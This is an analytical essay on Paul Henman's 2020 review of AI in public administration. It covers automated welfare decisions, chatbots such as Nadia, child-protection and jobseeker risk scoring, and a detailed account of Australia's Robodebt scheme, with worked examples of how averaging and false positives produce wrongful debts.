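# Paul Henman on artificial intelligence in public services: possibilities, pitfalls and governance

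## The 2020 article and the government uses of AI it describes

Paul Henman is an Australian scholar of government computing and Professor of Digital Sociology and Social Policy at the University of Queensland. His article "Improving public services using artificial intelligence: possibilities, pitfalls, governance" came out in the *Asia Pacific Journal of Public Administration* in 2020. In it he reviews how governments use artificial intelligence (AI), sets out four challenges this raises for public administration, and outlines technical and governance measures to meet them.

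Henman has degrees in computer science and in sociology and social policy, and has worked in the public service. According to his University of Queensland staff page, *Professor Paul Henman*, he has studied automation in government and social services for more than 20 years. He is a chief investigator at the Australian Research Council's Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, where he leads the work on social services. His mix of training is unusual in his field. For *Digital Social Policy*, Henman (2022) searched four leading social policy journals, the oldest founded in 1967, and found only 11 research papers with "digital" in the title, abstract or keywords. He suggests one reason is that social scientists feel ill-equipped to examine technical matters.

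The journal ran the 2020 article at the head of a symposium, a set of papers from a November 2019 workshop at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, China. Podger (2020) introduced the papers in *Public sector use of new technology*. He observed that some of the problems Henman raises are old ones that AI makes worse, while others arise because AI lets governments do new things. Henman (2020) is a review that draws on more than 60 earlier works, so the evidence for its claims has to come from those works and from what governments have done since.

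### Written rules and learned rules

Henman's subject is machine learning, software that learns its rules from data rather than having a programmer write them. He regards "AI" as largely a marketing name for it. Automated decision-making (ADM) is a broader term for any use of software to make, or help make, official decisions, whether the rules are hand-written or learned.

In a hypothetical rent assistance scheme, a hand-written rule might pay applicants who earn less than $1,000 a fortnight and have a lease in their own name. A programmer copies each condition from the law, and a rejected applicant can ask which one they failed. The agency might also want to know which claims will probably end in an overpayment, but no statute lists the signs. Its developers therefore collect 100,000 old claims, mark each as overpaid or correctly paid, and run a program that adjusts the weight on every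 recorded detail (age, postcode, number of jobs, how often income changed) until the weighted total separates the two groups as well as it can. The resulting formula gives each new claim a score, such as 0.7. Nobody wrote that formula by hand, and a claimant can do little with the answer "your score was 0.7".

Australia's Department of Social Security began paying pensioners electronically in 1967, and for decades, as Henman recounts, computers mostly took over routine work such as calculating benefits and keeping records. Governments then began using them for decisions that had required an official's judgement. Machine learning, in which systems learn rules from data, is the latest stage of that shift, but it has not replaced rules written by people. The OECD's *AI in public service design and delivery* describes governments adopting "rules as code", which means writing their rules in a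 form machines can process, alongside the ordinary legal text.

### Three uses

The article covers automated decisions, chatbots that give information and advice, and public safety and security.

An automated decision-making (ADM) system takes in records about a person and produces a decision or a recommendation to an official. Governments hope for lower staff costs, consistent treatment, fewer errors and, more recently, less fraud. Henman cautions that computers have raised productivity without necessarily saving money. His 2022 list of controversial cases includes SyRI, which the Dutch government used to look for benefit fraud. SyRI combined records such as those on work, tax, benefits, debts and housing, compared them with the government's secret risk model, and produced reports on people for officials to investigate. A court in The Hague struck down the law behind it in February 2020.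 SyRI did not itself cut off anyone's payments, so a definition of ADM has to include software that only helps officials decide.

Australia's most ambitious attempt at a chatbot was Nadia, a virtual assistant with a human face and the voice of the actor Cate Blanchett. The National Disability Insurance Agency, which runs the country's disability support scheme (the NDIS), presented it in February 2017. People would speak or type their questions in any of 32 languages. The agency wanted to ease the load on a hotline that took 8,000 calls a week, and the officials building Nadia also hoped to help people who could not use a keyboard. In June 2017, iTnews' *No launch date in sight for govt's Nadia virtual assistant* reported that the developers had assembled 3,500 basic sets of questions and answers and linked about 12 technologies. The first version had to wait until the caller stopped talking,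 turn the speech into text and send the text to IBM's Watson platform, a process that took about 30 seconds.

Nadia never got past piloting. By December 2018, according to iTnews' *NDIS' great bot hope Nadia takes more time off for stress leave*, the agency was describing it as "temporarily postponed" because the agency had to reform its own processes first and speech recognition was still immature. Others point to politics. Cotton (2017), in *Rumours swirl that NDIS’s $3.5m star-studded AI-project has been dumped*, cited anonymous sources who believed the failed online census and the Robodebt welfare debt scheme had frightened decision-makers. Johnson (2023), who headed the project, also blames Robodebt in *NADIA*. The 30-second delay is the best documented of these causes, since the responsible department's chief information officer described it to a Senate committee while still promoting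 the project. But such a delay is a reason to wait for better technology, and the agency never brought Nadia back. Fear of another scandal would explain that better, although the evidence for it comes from anonymous sources and from Johnson, who has a stake in the project's reputation.

The legal scholar Terry Carney (2023), in *The Automated Welfare State*, thinks the agency was right to stop, because Nadia needed continuing access to a large number of real clients to become accurate, and those clients would have been exposed to its mistakes while it learned. Park and Humphry (2019) were more regretful, treating Nadia as a system that could have included more people and whose benefits went unrealised. The two positions are compatible if the agency could have limited the chatbot to simple questions about the scheme and had a person handle anything that concerned an individual's support.

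Public safety and security agencies use AI to identify people and to assess their risk of reoffending. The University of Queensland's list of Henman's publications includes a 2018 submission to the Australian Parliament on a bill about face-matching services. Face-matching software turns a photograph into a set of numbers, compares them with the numbers for stored photographs, and returns the most likely matches, so that an agency can check identities faster than staff could by eye. COMPAS, a system in American criminal justice that Henman discusses in his 2022 article, uses a person's criminal record and answers to a questionnaire to score their risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Officials consult the score in parole and sentencing decisions, hoping to judge risk more consistently than individual judges and parole boards do unaided.

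### Patterns, sorting, prediction

Face matching and COMPAS are both used in public safety, but face matching identifies a person, while COMPAS predicts what a person will do. According to Carney, Henman observes on p. 210 of the article that the risks of AI are lowest when it recognises patterns, higher when it sorts people into categories, and highest when it makes predictions.

Services Australia, the agency that delivers social security through Centrelink, provides an example of pattern recognition. Its machine-learning system reads, classifies and files the documents people send in with their claims. If the system mistakes a payslip for a bank statement, anyone who opens the file can see the error.

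Carney's example of sorting is a 2021 proposal for the NDIS. Assessors would have scored each applicant's capacity to function, and software would have turned the scores into one of 400 template funding packages. The agency wanted to make access fairer between disability groups and between people with and without good medical reports, and to cut staff costs and processing times. Critics called it "robo-planning" and expected smaller, less suitable packages. Ministers shelved the proposal on 9 July 2021. An error here is harder to see than a misfiled payslip, because a template may look reasonable but not suit the person who receives it.

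Predictive tools estimate, for example, which jobseekers will stay unemployed or which children are at risk of harm. Unlike with other uses of AI, nobody can check the output against the facts at the time of the decision, because the event has not happened yet. Henman objected in 2022 that this means treating people differently because of "calculated futures, not actualities".

The ordering is plausible, but it ranks tasks and leaves out how an agency deploys them. A rough estimate of harm would multiply the number of cases by the error rate, the share of errors that nobody corrects, and the harm each of those errors does. In an invented example, a document reader handles 2 million documents a year and misfiles 1% of them, or 20,000. If staff catch nine in ten, 2,000 mistakes still affect claims. A fraud model scores 20,000 disaster-relief claims and flags 1,000, of which 700 are honest.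 If staff examine every flag and wrongly refuse only 5% of the honest claimants, 35 people lose money they were owed, though all 700 face a delay. The document reader, the simplest use, then does more damage than the fraud model, provided a misfiled document harms a claimant about as much as a refusal.

Without staff involved in either system, however, the reader makes errors in 1% of cases and the fraud model in at least 3.5%. The error rates per case match Henman's ranking again. That ranking is best read as assuming that other factors are equal, which they seldom are in government.

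Australian experience supports this reading. Robodebt raised debts by arithmetic on tax data, without predicting anything, and affected approximately 450,000 people, according to The New Daily (2026). The targeted compliance framework, which penalises unemployed people who miss their obligations, also runs on automated rules. The government began suspending some of the framework's most severe penalties because of an error-riddled IT system and failures to implement social security policy. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported in October 2026, more than two years later, that these penalties would resume the following week. Both schemes did widespread harm without machine learning, so strictly speaking neither belongs on Henman's scale. An agency that used only the scale to decide which systems to scrutinise would have missed both.

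However, a prediction meant only to advise may end up deciding the outcome, because officials can stop questioning the computer's output, a habit researchers call automation bias. Carney also notes that Australian caseworkers have had little scope to override the category that a jobseeker tool assigns, whereas caseworkers in Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia keep the final say. The same kind of prediction is therefore riskier in Australia. A human check protects people only if the official has the time, information and authority to disagree.

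Henman groups the difficulties these uses create into four challenges: making correct decisions without discriminating; keeping decisions lawful and procedurally fair; making clear who is accountable for a decision and how the system reached it; and managing the power AI gives governments over people.

### Government use since 2020

The most visible change since the article is generative AI, software that composes new text, images or sound on request. Unlike Nadia, whose developers had to prepare answers in advance, a generative system produces its own. Much of its use in government is by officials in their office work. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*, a log of changes to that Australian department's public statement on AI, records a large expansion in February 2026. The statement now lists Microsoft's Copilot and the transcription service Otter AI among the tools in use,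 and staff use them to summarise documents and transcripts of parliamentary hearings. The department promises that a human checks every output and that its AI does not deal directly with the public. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement* also reports that the department uses no AI for compliance or fraud detection.

Henman anticipated part of this. In a passage from the 2020 article in the University of Queensland's *Researcher biography*, he expected governments to rely more on tools that outside companies develop and sell "off the shelf". Copilot and Otter AI are such tools. He was thinking about who is accountable for mistakes, a question that is easier to leave open when a tool produces a meeting summary than when it produces a decision about a pension.

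Services Australia has gone further with prediction, but cautiously. In early 2025 its officials told a Senate committee about machine-learning trials. Information Age's *Centrelink defends AI pilots* describes a model that flagged possibly fraudulent disaster-relief claims for staff to examine before payment. *Centrelink decision-making based on AI still a 'long way off'* describes another trial, which aimed to help clear a backlog of cases that turn out to involve no debt. Both tools prompted staff rather than making decisions, and the agency's chief executive said it was "a long, long way" from putting anything into production. The agency has also tested machine learning to spot identity theft, so that criminals cannot redirect a customer's payments.

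Information Age's *Centrelink trials AI to detect fraud, prioritise debts* (2025) reports that the agency built an earlier tool in 2014, which searched ten years of customer records for the demographic characteristics of people it had overpaid. The agency later discontinued the tool. Predictive profiling of welfare recipients in Australia was therefore already six years old when Henman's review appeared. The newer trials are, if anything, narrower, since the fraud model targets fraud while the 2014 tool covered non-compliance and debt generally.

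The agency persists because of its scale. It handles around 9 million digital interactions a week, according to Information Age's *Services Australia releases AI and automation strategy*, which covers the agency's three-year plan of 2025. iTnews' *Services Australia refines public data to guide external AI use* reports that the agency is widening its interest to predictive analytics, deep learning and generative AI, and already uses AI in its voice-operated telephone routing. For now, members of the public encounter AI there only in limited cases, chiefly through digital assistants that do a modest version of Nadia's job by answering questions about services.

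UNDP's *AI for the next generation of public services* (2025) finds that many Asian and Pacific governments already use AI-enabled systems to automate routine administration and process applications, though infrastructure, regulation and institutional capacity vary widely across the region.

Australia has returned to sorting disabled people into support packages. CathNews, summarising an investigation by The Guardian, described a planning model due from mid-2026 in which a computer program generates each NDIS participant's support plan and staff cannot amend it. Weisenberger (2026) reported in *Robodebt encore?* that Parliament passed an NDIS bill in August 2026 amid official denials about automation. The program would rank in the middle of Henman's scale, below the fraud model that Services Australia was still only testing. But staff can dismiss the fraud model's flags, a discretion they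 would not have over support plans under the planning model as described.

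## Error, bias and control over people

The first challenge Henman sets out, accuracy and bias, is closely linked in practice to the fourth, power. This is because an agency that wrongly classes someone as a risk can usually stop that person's payments, demand documents or send an investigator to their home.

### How errors arise

Some errors come from gaps in the records. When Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began scoring reports of child neglect in August 2016, it showed a score only if a child in the report already had a number in the county's files. Newborns and infants often had none, even though they suffer the highest rates of maltreatment and death. Their parents might also have had long histories with the county. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), the county dropped the restriction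 after four months.

Other errors come from using a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the law requires. Robodebt's income averaging was one. Carney describes another in Australia's disability pension. Applicants originally had to show that they themselves were 85% incapable of work. In the 1990s the government began assessing instead whether people with that class of impairment could, in theory, do any job anywhere in the country, and it required a minimum score on a set of impairment tables. These and related changes significantly reduced the number of people who qualified. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Queensland explainer, Yarnold, Henman and colleagues warn against careless use of proxies, citing American tools that count a parent's receipt of welfare as a sign that a child is at risk.

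Rare events cause trouble even when the records and the proxy are good. In an invented example, an agency pays 1,000,000 people and overpays 1% of them, or 10,000. Its tool catches 90% of the overpaid (9,000 people) and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990,000 (49,500 people). It therefore flags 58,500 people, of whom only about 15% were overpaid. If *p* is the share of people overpaid, *s* the share of those whom the tool catches, and *f* the share of everyone else whom it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are correct is

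*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The result is low because correctly paid people outnumber the overpaid by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false positives. Even if the developers cut *f* from 5% to 1%, the tool would wrongly flag 9,900 people and correctly flag 9,000. Overall accuracy obscures this problem, because the tool classifies about 95% of people correctly, while a program that flagged nobody would be right about 99% of them.

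If the agency sends debt notices automatically, without an officer checking the flags, each of the 49,500 people wrongly flagged has to prove they owe nothing, perhaps with payslips from years ago. A caseworker who saw 500 clients a year and wrongly suspected 5% of the honest ones would wrong about 25 people. Two thousand such caseworkers would wrong about as many people as the tool does. But software makes the same mistake about everyone in the same circumstances, while caseworkers would make different mistakes, so a client whom one disbelieved might convince the next.

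### Past decisions as training data: Allegheny County

A model trained on past decisions tends to repeat their faults. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, uses its Family Screening Tool on reports of neglect. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of every abuse allegation, so the county does not use the tool for those. Henman's article cites the developers' account of their methods and the evaluation the county commissioned from Stanford University.

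When a report comes in, a screener reads the allegation and runs the tool. The tool draws on records about everyone in the household and any alleged perpetrator, including earlier reports, court and jail records, and the child's birth record. It estimates each child's risk of a court-ordered removal from home within two years and shows the highest estimate as a score from 1 to 20. According to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), the screener sees a high-risk notice if the score is above 17 and the family has a child aged 16 or under. An investigation then becomes the default, and a supervisor must approve any decision to close the report. The investigator who visits the family does not see the score.

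In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Allegheny County tells the public that the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm". But the score uses removal from home as a proxy for harm, and removal depends on what caseworkers and judges do as well as on what parents do. The developers left race out of the inputs, but that does not solve this problem. If officials used to remove Black children more readily than white children in equal danger, anything in the records that is more common among Black families will help to predict removal. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan, where reports about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than reports about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment.

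The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) audited the tool together. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* treats the developers' design choices as policy decisions. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023) adds that some predictors cast "permanent suspicion" on families, who have no way to clear themselves. These predictors use a family's history in the county's files, which the family cannot change even if it changes how it lives.

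Researchers disagree about the tool's effect on racial gaps, partly because they compare it with different things. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, calculated what would have happened if the county had investigated every child the tool rated high-risk and no others. They compared this with what staff actually did before and after the tool was introduced.

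| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

On these figures, the tool by itself would have more than doubled the gap, while staff using it left the gap about the same. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the last row is purely theoretical, since the county never meant the tool to run without people. They studied 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019 and found that the tool narrowed an 11-point gap in investigations by 3.3 points. It also cut the gap in home removals by 1.7 points, or nearly half. Two of the three researchers helped to build the tool, but their study design is careful. For removals, they got similar results when they used abuse reports, which the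 tool could not affect, as a control group.

Both findings can be true. Rittenhouse and colleagues found the improvement mostly among high-scoring reports, where the default pushes staff to treat Black and white families with the same score alike. But the default doesn't correct bias in the scores themselves, and Stapleton and colleagues' figures show that more Black children get high scores.

The Stanford evaluation does not fit either account well. In its summary, the county credits the tool with reducing racial disparities in cases opened for services, but the evaluators concluded that there were "no large or consistent differences" between racial groups in the outcomes they measured. They did find that staff using the tool identified more children who turned out to need help, although the improvement faded somewhat over time. The county also changed its rules on home visits when it introduced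 the tool, which makes it harder to tell whether the tool caused these results.

Much depends on the staff, who investigated only 61% of the reports that the tool marked for mandatory investigation. A technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores for a time, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. The county, which still uses the tool, treated the 61% in its 2019 summary as something to look into. If it pressed staff to comply more often, it could lose some of this protection against wrong scores.

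### Unequal error rates: Flemish jobseekers

The Flemish public employment service, VDAB, uses a model to predict how likely each jobseeker is to find work and identify people at risk of long-term unemployment. One version labelled about a third of new jobseekers as high-risk because their predicted chance of having a job after six months was below 45%. This was more accurate than picking people at random or labelling everyone with little education as high-risk.

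Desiere and Struyven (2020), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to classify Jobseekers*, looked at jobseekers who went on to find a job, for whom a high-risk label was therefore wrong. With the model set for maximum accuracy, those of foreign origin were 2.6 times more likely than others to get this label.

A ratio like that does not prove that anyone built the model badly. Suppose, in an invented example, that a tool flags 400 of 1,000 jobseekers in one group and 200 of 1,000 in another. In both groups, 60% of those flagged and 20% of the rest stay unemployed, so a flag indicates the same risk in either group. In the first group, 640 people find work, and the tool had flagged 160 of them, or 25%. In the second, 720 find work, and the tool had flagged 80, or 11%. Among people who found work, those in the first group were more than twice as likely to have been flagged, only because their group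 has more unemployment. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2016 that when groups differ in this way, no imperfect score can both indicate the same risk in each group and have equal error rates. Someone therefore has to make a political decision about which kind of equality matters more.

Studies differ on how much accuracy is lost when a model is made fairer. Desiere and Struyven describe a trade-off and offer a graphical tool to help policymakers see it. Achterhold and colleagues are more optimistic. They found that most methods of reducing bias in a model built for Austria's employment service made it fairer without making it less accurate. That model would have misclassified more than 30% of jobseekers, though, so it may have had unusual room for improvement. It was also biased in the opposite direction, tending to wrongly place women among those with good prospects, a group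 that the Austrian service does not prioritise for support.

### Comparing tools with officials

Human caseworkers also make mistakes and show bias. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, point out that officials get tired, forget things and favour information that confirms what they already think. American judges' sentences vary with the defendant's race, and the result of a disability claim can depend heavily on which official handles it. Coglianese and Lai therefore judge a tool by whether it does better than the existing process at a specific task. They add that an agency may find it easier to fix one algorithm than to retrain a large workforce. This is a fair point, provided somebody notices the fault, since the algorithm applies it to every case until it is fixed.

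To settle this for a given task, an agency would randomly assign similar cases to staff alone, staff with the tool, or the tool alone. It would judge the results by an outcome that its own decisions do not determine, and count wrong flags and missed cases separately for each group of people. The choice of outcome matters as much as the randomisation. Stapleton and colleagues first found the Allegheny tool more accurate than staff using it, then slightly less accurate after the county supplied corrected data, so they drew no clear conclusion. They also noted that screeners do not agree that they should be predicting the outcomes the tool targets.

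Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, came closest to this ideal. They randomly gave child-protection teams in a Colorado county access to a similar tool for some of 4,681 cases, then checked hospital records. Injury admissions were 21% lower among children whose teams had access, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams did not simply follow the score. Their discussion notes suggest that a quick summary of the family's history let them focus on the new allegation.

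The trial had no group in which the tool alone made the decisions, which would have been illegal and impractical, so the finding that staff with the tool would do better than the tool alone comes from modelling. The trial also provides little evidence about race, since only 4% of the children were Black. In Allegheny, about half of reports involve a Black child, but there was no randomised trial there. For child protection, the evidence favours giving a tool to staff who are free to ignore it. It does not support automated debt notices, which are sent without an official looking at the case.

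### Profiling and power

Henman's fourth challenge would arise even if a tool made no errors. Profiling divides a population into groups so that a government can treat each one differently. The government might pay low-risk claimants at once, ask others for more documents, and interview the rest. Henman examined the policy and ethical issues this raises in *E-government, targeting and data profiling* (2005), 15 years before the 2020 article.

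Watching a group more closely also produces evidence that seems to justify the closer watching. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 claimants and 50 overpayments. If the agency randomly checks 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, it should find about 30 overpayments in the first and 10 in the second. A model trained on those findings will rate the first group as three times as risky, giving the agency a reason to check it even more. The agency could not detect the mistake from this data, because it never checked most of the second group.

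A government also decides whom to profile. In *The social division of welfare surveillance* (2008), Henman and Greg Marston drew on the British scholar Richard Titmuss, who had argued that tax concessions and employer benefits are forms of welfare too. They found that the state watches people on public benefits much more closely than those who receive the other kinds. Greater accuracy would not fix this inequality. If an agency ran a flawless overpayment model on pensioners and the unemployed but had nothing similar for tax concessions, every flag would be correct and enforcement would still fall mainly on the poor.

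Whether a classification hurts someone depends largely on what the agency uses it for. Carney calls the effect of belonging to a racial minority on a jobseeker's risk band "either bitter or sweet". It is sweet if the band gives access to voluntary training, and bitter if it leads to compulsory, punitive programs such as work for the dole. So the 2.6 figure from Flanders could mean that people of foreign origin received unneeded help or faced undeserved pressure. Slides in Maynooth University's *Digitalisation in Public Employment and Guidance Services* also distinguish supporting jobseekers from monitoring them.

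VDAB now does some of both. Belga's *Less than one-fifth of Flemish unemployed have a good chance* reports that the agency assessed all 213,429 registered jobseekers, partly with an AI model, and found that only 18% had a better than even chance of finding work within six months. A 50% threshold for "high-risk" would include roughly 175,000 people, so choosing the threshold is itself a large policy decision. Zwaenepoel and Zanoni (2025) studied a VDAB dashboard that displays jobseekers' efforts to find work. The agency introduced it partly to make decisions fairer, but it can equally help a caseworker decide who is not trying hard enough.

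### Disability and aged-care assessments in 2026

In Australia, the argument has moved to people who need care. Weisenberger (2026), in *The robot decides. The algorithms taking charge of our health*, reported in November 2026 that algorithms were assessing the needs of aged-care applicants and NDIS participants. She also reported that one in four people then being assessed for aged care would never meet their assessor. Weisenberger is a critic of these systems. Remote assessment makes poor data more likely, though it does not by itself show that the results are wrong. An assessor on the telephone cannot see the stairs or the unwashed dishes, and an older person who says "I manage" may be too proud to explain how.

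The proxy problem also arises in scoring people for the NDIS. Carney thought the scoring tool proposed for applicants in 2021, and later shelved, might not reflect the test in the legislation, and that participants might not understand their scores. The same risks apply to the computer-generated support plans due from mid-2026. Two people with the same mobility score may need very different amounts of help if one lives with a healthy partner and the other lives alone.

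Errors of this kind also produce fewer complaints than false debts do. Someone who needs 16 hours of help a week but gets 10 may never learn that a different answer was possible, and depends on the same agency for those 10 hours. The government could check for these errors better by having experienced assessors visit a random sample of people, without knowing what the software had decided, than by counting complaints. It could then publish how often, and for whom, the assessors and the software disagreed.

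## Legality, due process and responsibility: what Henman drew from Robodebt

Someone who receives a wrong decision needs to be able to find out why it was made and get it changed. Henman's second challenge, administrative justice, concerns whether official decisions about individuals are fair and lawful, and how people can contest them. It includes due process, which is a person's right to know the case against them, to answer it, and to have it decided according to law. His third challenge is accountability and explanation.

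Henman wrote about both problems in *The computer says 'DEBT'* in 2017, while Robodebt was still running. The paper, which the 2020 article cites, draws on press reports, two official inquiries and his own research on Centrelink's administration.

### From data match to debt collector

Whiteford (2021) recounts in *Debt by design* that Australian governments have compared welfare records with tax records since 1991. Before Robodebt, an officer looked at each mismatch, and the department collected details from employers before deciding whether the person owed anything. In the 2015 budget, the government promised to save $1.7 billion over five years, partly by automating this work. The new online system started in July 2016.

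Robodebt's software compared the annual income recorded at the tax office with the income a person had reported to Centrelink. If the two differed, it sent a letter asking the person to log in to a government website and confirm or correct the figure. If the person did not reply, or could not show what they had earned in each fortnight, the software spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. It then recalculated the benefit and raised a debt for the difference. Centrelink took the money out of current clients' payments and passed former clients' debts to private collectors. According to Henman, no official had to do anything once the process began.

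This made opening a case very cheap. The number of "debt interventions" rose from 20,000 in 2015–16 to nearly 800,000 in 2016–17, according to Senate committee figures that Whiteford cites.

### How averaging produced false debts

Australian law bases unemployment benefits on what a person earns each fortnight, so that people get help when they have little or no income. An annual total does not show when the person earned the money.

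Suppose a hypothetical benefit pays $600 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $150. A worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, then earns nothing and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year. They report all of this correctly and receive 13 × $600 = $7,800, which is what they are due.

The tax office has only the worker's income for the year, $26,000. Averaging spreads this evenly at $1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights when the worker had no job. At that income the benefit would fall by half of $850, or $425, leaving $175. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of $425 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits and raises a debt of $5,525, although the worker owes nothing.

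Averaging sometimes gives the right result. If someone drew this benefit all year and earned $400 and $800 in alternate fortnights, the correct reductions would be $125 and $325, which average $225, the same as the reduction for a steady income of $600. Averaging fails mainly for people who spend part of the year on benefits and part in work, and Henman notes that most recipients have fluctuating incomes and periods on and off payments. It can also understate real overpayments. A claimant who hid income of $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights on the benefit, then lived on savings for the rest of the year, would owe $5,525 but be billed for only $2,275.

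Henman also found a fault in how the software matched employers. A client might give Centrelink the name on the shopfront while the employer gave the tax office its registered business name. The software then treated one job as two and doubled the person's income. Under the same invented rules, someone who earns $500 every fortnight should receive $425, and averaging causes no error because the income never varies. But if the software counts the job twice, it calculates a benefit of $175 and, over a full year, a false debt of $6,500.

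Henman pointed out that better programming could have fixed the second fault by matching two names that belonged to the same business. Averaging was the department's chosen method, so better programming could not have fixed the first fault. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in 2017 that the system calculated correctly when it had the right data and used averages when data were missing. Henman concluded that the algorithm had failed to apply the law. Both findings can be true because software can correctly carry out unlawful instructions.

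### The lost right to answer

Most of Henman's 2017 criticism concerns procedure. Centrelink officers no longer checked the matches, and managers told them not to step in even when they suspected a mistake. Staff in offices and call centres had to send people who disputed a debt back to the website, which was sometimes down.

People had 21 days to respond to the first letter. If they did not, the system's calculation stood and a 10% surcharge could be added, which would bring the false debt in the example to $6,077.50. Social security law allows the surcharge for people who refuse to cooperate, but the software applied it to anyone who had not replied or had not given an accepted excuse. Some of them had never seen the letter, and the department acknowledged that more than 6,500 of the 217,403 notices issued by March 2017 went to out-of-date addresses.

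Those who did reply might have to prove what they had earned up to six years earlier, although Centrelink advised people to keep evidence of income for six months. Centrelink sometimes already held the payslips, but its staff could not enter them into the process, and it reportedly refused to give people copies from their files. Until a later update, the system also ignored the markers Centrelink had placed on the records of vulnerable clients.

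Henman describes Robodebt as a reversal of "innocent until proven guilty". The phrase comes from criminal law, but most of the people affected received a bill rather than a criminal charge. Whiteford explains more precisely that the Social Security Act requires the government to prove that a debt exists, whereas Robodebt made individuals disprove it. A false match would have done far less harm if an officer had needed evidence before sending a bill.

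The notices also did not explain how Centrelink had arrived at the sum. Centrelink could have written "We divided your taxable income by 26" on one line, and the worker in the example could have answered it at once. The calculation was simple, so the lack of transparency in this case came from the agency's choices.

### Who answered for it

In November 2019 the Federal Court found central features of the scheme unlawful, and the government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income. A year later it settled a class action, agreeing to repay $720 million, drop claims for another $398 million and pay $112 million in compensation, including legal costs. After an appeal, the government offered another $475 million in September 2025, iTnews reported.

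The Robodebt Royal Commission, which was Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. Its report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, concluded that averaging, as the department used it, did not give accurate results or comply with the Social Security Act. The report also examined the lawyers, the appeals tribunal, the Ombudsman and the information commissioner, any of whom might have stopped the scheme. Terry Carney, in the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), called Robodebt a complete breakdown of the checks and balances on government.

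Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher at RMIT University, wrote about the final report and thought automation made responsibility harder to assign because it separates people from decisions. That is a real risk, but it explains little about Robodebt, where officials decided to use averaging, others approved the budget measure, and ministers defended it in public. The commission had very little direct evidence from those involved, so it had to reconstruct events from emails and briefings. *Ignoring harm, saving face* (2025), a study of the senior public servants, describes how they cast doubt on legal advice and sidelined colleagues who raised concerns.

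Findings about individuals came much later, in March 2026, when the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services in 2015, during work on the Cabinet submission for the proposal that became Robodebt. The commission made no such finding against the other four. A scheme can therefore do enormous harm even if only a small part of it meets the legal test for corruption, which leaves a good deal of responsibility that no court or commission will assign to any individual.

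### Was Robodebt an AI failure?

When the royal commission into Robodebt reported, Anton van den Hengel, director of the Centre for Augmented Reasoning in Adelaide, objected to people blaming AI. The centre's *ROBODEBT NEEDED MORE AI, NOT LESS* (2023) described the scheme as "ordinary human decision-making applied at scale". He was right that it used no machine learning.

Van den Hengel went further, telling Bushell-Embling (2023), in *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures*, that "if AI had been involved we'd never have had Robodebt", because AI has no ideology. This does not follow, since he also described AI as programs that do what people ask of them, and the government was asking for $1.7 billion in savings. Lacking an ideology would not have stopped a learned model from being used to pursue that target.

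Henman agrees that technology was not the root of the problem. He made a submission to the royal commission in 2023, and the University of Queensland lists his 2025 article in the *Australian Journal of Social Issues*, "Robodebt cultures and useful idiots: why Robodebt was not a techno-failure". The 2017 paper concluded that the algorithm had not performed as intended, but it also traced the scheme to a budget measure and called it "born as a political actor, but clothed in technical efficiency". The later title therefore seems to mark a change of emphasis rather than a retreat. In 2017 an outsider could still think averaging was a design error. By 2025 the royal commission had shown how officials put concerns about its legality aside, so it seems odd to describe software that did what they wanted as a failure.

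Other researchers also place the fault outside the technology, but they disagree about where it lies. Graycar and Masters (2021), in *A failure of artificial intelligence*, call the process malign and think it was meant, directly or collaterally, to harm and stigmatise welfare recipients. The ANU's *How rebuilt institutions can prevent another Robodebt* gives a more mundane explanation: for 30 years, senior officials had extended compliance measures a little further to meet each annual budget. This better explains how so many people could go along with the scheme at the start. It is less convincing for the later years, because Whiteford finds that policymakers seem to have known by the first half of 2017 that the scheme was unlawful, and kept it going until 2019.

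By contrast, Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2023), in *Robodebt*, present the scheme as an exemplary case of a failed IT project. That description fits the duplicate employers and the unreliable website well. It fits averaging less well, because the worker in the example would still have received a bill for $5,525 even if the project had been delivered on time and had matched every employer correctly.

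### What a learned model would add

Moynihan argues in *Robodebt* that the scheme's lessons become more relevant in the age of AI. This is plainly true of the lessons about procedure, because an agency that removes staff checks, sets a short deadline and makes people disprove its claims will treat them unfairly whether a programmer wrote the rule or a machine learned it.

A learned model would make Robodebt's decisions even harder to explain. But suppose Centrelink had replaced averaging with a model that estimated each fortnight's earnings from a person's occupation, employer and work history. Its estimates would probably have been more accurate than dividing by 26. It might have detected that the worker in the example had lost a job, and Centrelink might then have raised no debt. This is the strongest argument for van den Hengel's view that Robodebt needed more AI.

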